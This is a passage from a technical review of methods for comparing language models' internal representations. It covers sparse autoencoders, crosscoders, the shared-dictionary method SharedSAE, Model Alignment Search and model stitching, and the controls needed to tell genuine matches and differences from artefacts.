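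The surviving pairs seem to be real matches. The researchers had paired the latents by activity, so they could use the latents' directions as a separate check. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they compared the two sets of directions using SVCCA, one of the measures unaffected by stretching. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random.

The other 80% is much harder to interpret. Some pairs failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the match, such as responding to punctuation. The researchers used only 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would have been active about twice. The two Llama dictionaries also differed in size and type.

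### Two dictionaries for one model

Even with plenty of text and identical settings, many latents would still lack a partner, because two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. They found the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this criterion, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

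So about 19,000 latents in the Pythia dictionary had no counterpart, although the model had not changed. In a comparison of two versions, all of them would look like differences.

Training more dictionaries on the old model helps only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Reading the unmatched latents doesn't resolve the question either, because many have a clear meaning. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner, with an alignment of only 0.10, responds to characters inside longer words. Rarely active latents were the least likely to reappear, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare, dangerous feature.

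More training data makes dictionaries more reproducible, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much data is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 29% of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. For an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the share was 2%.

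Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Suppose several features lie in one plane, and an SAE covers the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane, but the closest directions across the two sets have a cosine of only 0.5, so all six latents would count as unmatched. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which shared a plane. With a new seed, the other 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

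An unmatched latent can therefore be a new feature, an old feature that the other dictionary missed, or the result of a different choice of axes. To tell which, a reviewer has to check the old model's activations, as latent scaling does for crosscoders.

### One set of latents, four encoders

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoid pairing by training one dictionary for four small base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's token-pairing algorithm to four models and collected about 4 million positions at which all four had processed the same text.

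Each model $m$ has its own encoder and decoder. The encoder turns the activation $x_m$ into strengths for the same 32,768 latents:

$$a_m=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^m_{\text{enc}}(x_m-b_m)+b^m_{\text{lat}}\right).$$

The method then selects a set $I$ of 128 latents for that position, sets all other strengths to zero, and decodes the remaining strengths. In SharedSAE, the models use the same latents, but each model has its own strength for each latent, whereas an ordinary crosscoder gives each latent one strength for all models.

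On half of the training steps, the selection is joint. The method divides each model's strengths by their overall length, adds them up, and keeps the 128 largest totals:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right).$$

The division matters because Gemma's activations are far larger than the other models'. Suppose the method must select one of three latents. Qwen's strengths are (0, 3, 4) and Gemma's are (800, 600, 0). Adding them gives (800, 603, 4), so the method would select latent 1, which is inactive in Qwen. Dividing each model's strengths by their length before adding gives (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so the method selects latent 2, which is active in both. In a trial without the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

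On the other half of the steps, training uses one randomly chosen model to select the latents for all four. This prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, in which a researcher studies one model without running the other three. When only Gemma was used to select latents, a dictionary trained with these steps explained 73% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 16% in an early trial without them.

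The loss includes each model's own reconstruction error and a cross-reconstruction error, which is measured by rescaling one model's strengths and feeding them into another model's decoder. The second term pushes latent 500 in Qwen to play the same role as latent 500 in Llama.

Ognev and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary crosscoder and two other shared dictionaries. The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) picks a random model to encode each batch and has every model decode it. *SPARC* (2025) describes a method with separate encoders and a joint selection at every step. The table gives averages over the four models on new text, with each model selecting alone where the method allows it. The last column shows how much of the model's next-token performance is kept when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 0% means the reconstruction does no better than always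 using the mean activation.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 83.1% | 96.3% |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 95.7% |
| USAE | 76.0% | 92.5% |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 57.4% | 88.2% |

SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs, so sharing a dictionary loses little. The crosscoder's low average comes largely from Gemma, where it explained 23% of the variance. On the other three models it explained 68 to 69%, about ten points less than SharedSAE. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder did much better with only two models and four times as many latents, so these results don't show that crosscoders generally do this badly.

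The researchers also predicted each model's activations from another's, either through the shared dictionary or with a linear map fitted on 1.7 million positions. The dictionary explained 73% of the variance and the linear map 61%, and the dictionary did better for all 12 ordered pairs of models. But the researchers rescaled the feature strengths using the length of the target model's own code at each position, which was not available to the linear map. In an earlier version, using a fixed scale for each model instead lowered the dictionary's score by nearly 6 points, about half of the 12-point lead. The dictionary is also a nonlinear map with far more weights, so a better fit alone doesn't make its correspondence more trustworthy.

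### Agreement built in by joint selection

To test whether a latent plays the same role in different models, Ognev and colleagues correlated its strength in one model with its strength in another over 300,000 new positions, counting its strength as zero where it was inactive. For each latent, they took the median over the six pairs of models, then they took the median over latents.

| Dictionary | Models select jointly | Each model selects alone |
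|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| USAE | not applicable | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, latents paired afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

With joint selection, SPARC looks best. When each model selects alone, its median drops to zero and SharedSAE leads.

The reason is that joint selection forces a latent to be switched on in all the models at the same positions. In the three-latent example, Qwen alone would select latent 3 and Gemma alone would select latent 1, but the joint rule makes them agree on latent 2. A correlation that includes zeros then comes out high even if the strengths are unrelated. Suppose a latent is on at a fraction $q$ of positions, the same ones in both models, and that its strengths there are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The correlation is

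$$\frac{(1-q)\mu^2}{(1-q)\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With 128 of 32,768 latents selected at a time, $q$ averages 0.4%. If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, the correlation is 0.80, and all of it comes from the shared on-off pattern.

SPARC's median of zero exaggerates its failure, though. At a typical position, the four models' separate selections had 49 of 128 latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma used only about 7,700 of SPARC's latents, while OLMo used 31,000. In pairs that include Gemma, the median therefore covers a small core of frequently used latents and is 0.74 to 0.77. In the other pairs, it covers thousands of rare latents that don't match, and these pull the overall median to zero. In this test, SPARC had also trained for only eight passes over the data, far fewer than SharedSAE. A comparison that is fairer in one way takes the same number of frequently used latents from each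 method and counts how many of a latent's 50 most activating positions coincide in two models. SharedSAE scored 33, USAE 28, SPARC 19 and the separate SAEs 13, which is the same order as before but with much smaller gaps.

SharedSAE's reported correlations are 1.8 times as high as those from training separate SAEs and pairing their latents afterwards (0.785 against 0.428). The pairing method favoured the separate SAEs, because each latent got its best partner even if another latent already had it. But two SAEs trained on Qwen alone with different seeds reached only 0.77, so part of the shortfall comes from the SAEs and would remain even if the models were identical. These SAEs also trained on just 3.9 million distinct positions, and the results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that more data might have made them easier to match.

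For the null, Ognev and colleagues shuffled latents instead of texts. Within each model, they swapped only latents that the model used about equally often, so that latents could not match just because they were common. In 100 such shuffles, the typical correlation was about zero, and the models shared about 3 of 128 selections. No shuffle reached the real scores. Another score measures how evenly the models use each latent, where 4 means that all four use it equally. SharedSAE scored 3.88, only slightly above the 3.65 for shuffled latents.

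This null can't detect agreement created by joint selection. Shuffling also breaks up the shared on-off pattern, so the correlation of 0.80 calculated above would easily pass the test. The problem shows up only when each model selects features separately.

Even then, training produces some of the agreement. When the researchers removed the cross-reconstruction term in an early version, each model's own reconstruction barely changed, but the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same models about equally well but give different estimates of how closely the models match. Comparing decoder directions avoids selection entirely. Among latents that all four models use, distances between directions correlated at 0.31 across models, compared with zero after shuffling. This supports a real correspondence, though a looser one than the 0.79 suggests.

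### Latents that only one model seems to use

SharedSAE is designed to find what models have in common, so it would be risky to treat the latents it doesn't identify as shared as a list of differences. Ognev and colleagues called a latent specific if only one model used it on at least 0.1% of tokens when each model selected latents on its own. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents met this definition. In a sample of 100,000, only 305 of them still did. Another 497 were shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model. Much of the original list was sampling noise, because the threshold in the smaller sample was only 20 uses, which a latent can easily cross or miss by chance.

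The larger sample had 1,144 specific latents, most of which correlated well with the other models under joint selection. For the 66 that didn't, the researchers ignored selection and checked whether the other models' encoders responded at the positions where the latent was strongest. The encoders responded for 41 of these latents and responded weakly for one more. The remaining 24 were active in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

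The four models come from different developers and probably have more than 24 differences. As in a crosscoder, features exclusive to one model are less likely than shared features to get a place in the dictionary's limited space. They also get support from only one model in the joint selection.

The method can also add a new model later by training only an encoder and a decoder for it, with everything else frozen. Ognev and colleagues did this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chat version of one of the four base models, and explained slightly more of its variance than an SAE trained on it alone. This could be useful for a series of releases, because descriptions of old latents could carry over. But the good fit doesn't show that chat training added no features. The new decoder can give any latent any direction, so a latent that the chat model would otherwise rarely use could come to represent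 a new feature while keeping its old label. The median correlation with the original models was 0.79, which would hardly change if this happened to a few dozen latents. To find such latents, a reviewer would have to look for those whose activity in the new model differs most from that in the old ones.

### Two unrelated features in one block

Some concepts need more than one direction. Days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle. A block crosscoder handles such concepts by replacing each latent with a small group of numbers, called a block, that switches on or off as a whole. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tested one on artificial data with 64 features shared by two models, 32 found only in model A and 32 found only in model B. The crosscoder often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B in the same block.

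An ordinary latent cannot easily represent different features in two models, because it has only one strength. If it stood for recipes in A and tax law in B, every recipe would add tax law to B's reconstruction. A block of three numbers avoids this problem because A's decoder can use only the first number, for recipes, while B's decoder uses the second and third, for tax law. Both reconstructions can then be exact. But a reviewer who checks only whether both decoders use the block would mistake the two features for one shared feature and leave both off the list of differences.

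Reserving some blocks for each model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do with latents, made these collisions much rarer, but the paper gives no rate. A reviewer could also check whether the two decoders use the same numbers within a block.

### A crosscoder with no difference to find

The opposite error needs a different control, to show how many exclusive features the method reports when there is no real difference. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control in a study of how parliamentary language has changed since 1803. Its crosscoders compare languages or historical periods instead of models. All the activations come from the same frozen language model, and each language or period has its own slot and decoder. A feature counts as specific to a slot if its direction there is at least four times as long as in any other slot.

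As a control, Bhatia and colleagues trained another crosscoder with the same settings but filled every slot with sentences from all the languages or periods mixed together. The slots did not differ systematically, so any specific feature was spurious. The team accepted the real crosscoder's division into shared and specific features only if it found at least twice as many specific features as the control. They also applied latent scaling to each specific feature.

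Their data make such a control especially necessary. The sentences in different slots match in length and broad topic but are not translations, so a feature present in one is often missing from another. A crosscoder might learn separate latents for each slot for this reason alone. Comparing two models on the same text avoids this problem, but the faults of the L1 penalty and the competition for space remain.

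The required ratio of two is lenient. If the real crosscoder found 1,000 specific features and the control found 500, the result would pass, though up to half of the 1,000 could be spurious. The study doesn't report the control's counts, which would be more informative than knowing that the result passed.

A developer could adapt the idea to a fine-tuned copy by randomly choosing, for each document, which model's activations go in which slot. Any latent that then looks exclusive to one slot is a false positive, and the number of these gives a baseline for the real comparison. This doesn't work if the successor's layers have a different width. In that case, the developer could compare the old model with a randomly rotated copy of itself, but this is easier than comparing it with a real successor because every feature has an exact counterpart in the copy.

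## Testing a match by moving activations between models

Ognev and colleagues judged SharedSAE's latents mainly by correlating their activity across models, but correlation cannot show that two matched directions have the same effect on a model's output. Suppose that in both an old and a new model, units 1 and 2 both become more active whenever a request is harmful. In the old model, high activity in unit 1 causes the later layers to produce a refusal and unit 2 has no effect, while in the new model only unit 2 has this effect. Unit 1 in the old model correlates perfectly with unit 1 in the new one, but changing unit 1 affects refusals only in the old model.

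A researcher can expose the mistake by intervening on the new model. She runs the old model on a harmful request and the new model on a harmless one, copies the old model's value for unit 1 into unit 1 of the new model, and lets the new model finish. If the match were right, the new model would refuse, but it doesn't. It does refuse when she copies the value into unit 2 instead. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a simple test of this kind when they moved steering vectors from Llama to Qwen.

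### Exchanging one variable

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) develops this idea into a general method (MAS). Most of the experiments use small networks trained to count. A network reads 1 to 20 symbols followed by a trigger, then has to output the same number of response symbols and stop. Its activation must contain the count in some form, probably spread over many units along with other information.

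For each frozen network, MAS learns a matrix $Q$, which is an orthogonal map with one overall rescaling. The aim is for the first $k$ coordinates of $Qh$ to hold the count and the others to hold everything else. To move the count from network A to network B, the method computes

$$h_B^{\text{new}}=Q_B^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,Q_Bh_B+D\,Q_Ah_A\right],$$

where $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. B then continues from the new activation.

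Suppose A stores the count in its first unit and B in its second, with B's space turned by 90 degrees, as in the toy example from the opening section. A has counted to 7 and its activation is (7, 2). B has counted to 3 and its activation is (−5, 3). In the common coordinates these are (7, 2) and (3, 5). Replacing only B's first common coordinate with A's gives (7, 5), which becomes (−5, 7) in B's original coordinates. B should now output seven symbols, and its first unit is still −5.

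Training adjusts the matrices until the altered network produces the correct output for the new count. The exchanges run from A to B, from B to A, and between two runs of the same network. The same-network exchanges make $Q$ less likely to capture activity that the network doesn't use. Grant scores the result on new exchanges and reports the score for the worst direction.

Stitching, the older method, replaces the whole activation instead of one part of it. Between two of the counting networks, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, while MAS needed about four dimensions. Grant explains that a stitch needs to produce only one adequate activation for each outcome, and can build it partly from activity that A does not use. Successful stitching is therefore weaker evidence that the two networks work the same way.

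### Where the exchange disagrees with similarity scores

Grant compared MAS with CKA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. The methods disagreed most informatively on a recurrent network, which updates a running state after each symbol, and a small transformer trained on the same counting task. Their hidden states had fairly high CKA and RSA scores, but exchanging the count between them mostly failed. This is because, as earlier work had shown, the transformer recomputes the count from the whole sequence at each step, so changing the state at one position doesn't change what it does next.

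Both networks may arrange the inputs alike, as the CKA score suggests, but it would have been a mistake to infer from the score that they count in the same way. The failed exchange also needs careful interpretation because it involves only one position at a time. For transformers, Grant therefore adds a version that exchanges activity at every position up to a chosen point.

RSA and the exchange also disagreed for recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed, but this disagreement came more from the score than from the networks. RSA was low at the embedding layer, although the exchange worked well there. When Grant replaced RSA's rank correlation with an ordinary one, the score rose to nearly its maximum.

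### Toxic and nontoxic copies of one model

Grant also compared fine-tuned copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Some copies were trained on toxic text and others on nontoxic text, with three random seeds for each. Every copy then continued 1,000 short passages. For each pair of copies, MAS exchanged activity at all positions up to a random point, and the altered copy had to predict the tokens that the other copy had written next.

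Toxic copies matched each other better than they matched nontoxic ones, but nontoxic copies matched each other no better than they matched toxic ones. Grant suggests diagnosing misalignment by comparing a new model with models known to be toxic or harmless. Given these results, only a toxic reference model would be useful.

A less interesting explanation is that toxic text may be easier to predict, for instance because it repeats itself more. Pairs of toxic copies would then score high, and a mixed pair would score about as low as a nontoxic pair because Grant reports only the worse direction. Both predictions match the results. Checking how well each copy predicts the other's text without any exchange would help to separate the two explanations.

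Copies of one model may not need a learned map. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), Sharma and Trivedi found that placing a base model's activations directly in a fine-tuned copy generally restored the base model's behaviour, and the text was usually fluent. This supports the assumption behind subtraction that the two models share coordinates, at least to the extent that the copy's later layers can still use the base model's activations.

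### Carrying features from a small model to a larger one

Moving activations between models of different widths requires a map. Chen and colleagues, whose linear maps Jiralerspong and Bricken used to audit their crosscoder, fitted two maps for each pair of models, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back. They minimised the squared difference between mapped and real activations, with a penalty if mapping to the larger model and back did not return the original activations. The table shows next-token prediction loss on web text, where lower is better.

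| Pair of models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller stitched into larger | Larger stitched into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

With GPT-2, the stitched model did about as well as the smaller model alone, which seems a good result given that the smaller model had done the early processing. With Gemma, the stitched model did much worse than the smaller model alone. Yet mapping Gemma 2B's activations to the larger model's space and back gave a loss of 2.53, close to the original 2.52. The map had kept the information, but in a form the larger model's later layers could not use well.

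The maps can also transfer a whole SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. One map converts the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, the smaller model's SAE reconstructs it, and the other map converts the result back. For Gemma, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 with the original SAE to 0.42 with the transferred one. The transferred SAE is therefore too inaccurate for finding small differences between versions, but it is a useful starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, training from a transferred SAE took 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance.

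A steering vector from Gemma 2B made the 9B model answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek, the transferred vector worked 4% of the time and the native one 87%. For French, the transferred vector worked 69% of the time and the native one 9%, so the native vectors are not a reliable baseline either. Vectors for languages common in web text tended to transfer better. Features tied to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, also transferred more consistently than features tied to meaning.

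Two smaller studies show that a mapping between models can fit well and still be unusable. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. On questions that require several facts, replacing the larger model's activations with the mapped ones cut its accuracy from 8.8% to 0.3%. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Reinserting the larger model's own activations with the same code changed nothing, so the code wasn't at fault. Because accuracy started at only 8.8%, the test could detect harm more easily than benefit.

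*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used a nonlinear map. For three pairs of models, the mapped activation matched the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50% of cases. Inserting the mapped activation during text generation moved the output toward the right question in only one pair, in 23% of 30 trials.

### A colour reader stitched to a digit reader

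A stitch can also succeed between networks that have learned different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain coloured images with no digits in them. They froze both networks and trained a small linear layer to connect the early part of the colour network to the later part of the digit network. They trained this layer on the coloured images, labelling red as 0, green as 1 and so on. The stitched network classified 100% of new coloured images correctly, while the digit network alone scored 99% on digits. By the usual standard, the two networks would count as fully compatible.

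Smith and colleagues then replaced the first network with random noise grouped into clusters, one per class. When they stitched the noise into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the stitched network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. They also successfully stitched a network trained on photographs into the last layers of one trained on birdsong.

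This probably happens because each sender already separates its inputs into tidy clusters. Suppose the colour network sends red to (1, 0) and green to (0, 1), and the digit network answers 0 if the first number is larger and 1 if the second is. Red then gives 0 and green gives 1 without any change. If the labels are reversed, the map only has to swap the two numbers. The map learns from the labels where to send each cluster, and the sender contributes no information about digits. Smith and colleagues confirmed that the matching depends on the labels by stitching a digit network to itself with every label moved up by one. When stitched at the later layers, the network learned to classify a 7 as an 8 with little or no loss of accuracy.

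### Controls for a trained map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that neuroscientists disagree about how much freedom to allow the map. Some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and others too restrictive. Restricting the map to a rotation is a natural first control, and it helped in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, but it would not by itself prevent the colour result. The swap in the toy example is an orthogonal map, and in a wide layer a rotation can carry any ten mutually perpendicular directions onto any other ten. Requiring a rotation is a demanding test only if the same rotation has to match many more than ten distinctions at once.

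Testing on new inputs does not solve the problem either. Smith and colleagues measured accuracy on images that were not used to train the stitch, and the overly flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues also generalised to new data.

Fitting the map without the task's labels works better. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared the two approaches by stitching layers of an image network to other layers of the same network, where each layer should match itself best. Maps trained on labels passed this test for only 64% of layers in one design and 24% in another, while maps fitted directly to the receiver's activations passed every time. The label-trained maps often produced activations that a detector could easily distinguish from the receiver's natural ones, yet the receiver still gave the right answers. A reviewer should therefore check both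 that the receiver gives the right answers and that the mapped activations resemble its natural ones.

A map fitted without labels doesn't match colours to digits on plain coloured images, because the digit network responds differently to a red square than to a 0. But if every 0 in the fitting data is also red, the map can still match red to 0. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) found this in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* with a network that had learned to classify photographs by a single coloured pixel. Its deeper layers appeared compatible with those of a network that recognised the objects, whether or not the map was trained on labels.

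They address this by fitting the map on images made from random noise, each adjusted until the first network's activation is almost the same as for a real photograph. If that network uses only the pixel, the adjusted image needn't contain a recognisable object, so the second network responds to it differently. With these images, agreement fell to chance. Text can't be adjusted as smoothly as an image, so for language models it may be more practical to write texts in which the usual cues conflict, such as harmful requests in polite language, and test the match on those.

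*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes another control, stitching from a network with random weights, to measure unwanted learning by the map. This would not expose the colour network, because its training did produce useful clusters, even though they were clusters of the wrong thing.

*Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a transferred vector carries information about the particular input. It compares that vector with one from a different story that has the same correct answer, scaled to the same length. In a group of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models judging moral stories, accuracy was 93.5% with the right story's vector, 84.9% with the other story's and 85.9% with none. In a group of three Qwen-based models, the right story's vector did no better than the other's, although a general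 push toward the correct answer had a strong effect. Without this comparison, the effect of that push could have been mistaken for a successful transfer. The method uses the correct answers to set each vector's direction, so the 93.5% measures the transfer and is not an accuracy anyone could reach in practice.

### Brains can be recorded but seldom rewritten

Brain researchers can rarely run such tests because they usually have no way to write a chosen pattern of activity into a person's brain. They can, however, feed a brain recording into an artificial network, as Sexton and Love did with a vision model in 2022. Haxby and colleagues showed that rotated responses predicted what someone was looking at, but they could not show that another brain could use those responses.

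Grant's partial substitute treats one of two networks as a brain that researchers can record but not alter. Instead of inserting a count of 7 into that network, the method pulls the mapped activation toward one recorded when the count was 7. In simulations, this worked better than stitching for transferring activations into that network. But Grant could verify that only because the "brain" was a network, and notes that a real brain would still require stimulation, for example by controlling neurons with light. With two language models whose weights are available, a reviewer can run the full test in both directions, and so has little reason to accept a match based on correlation alone.
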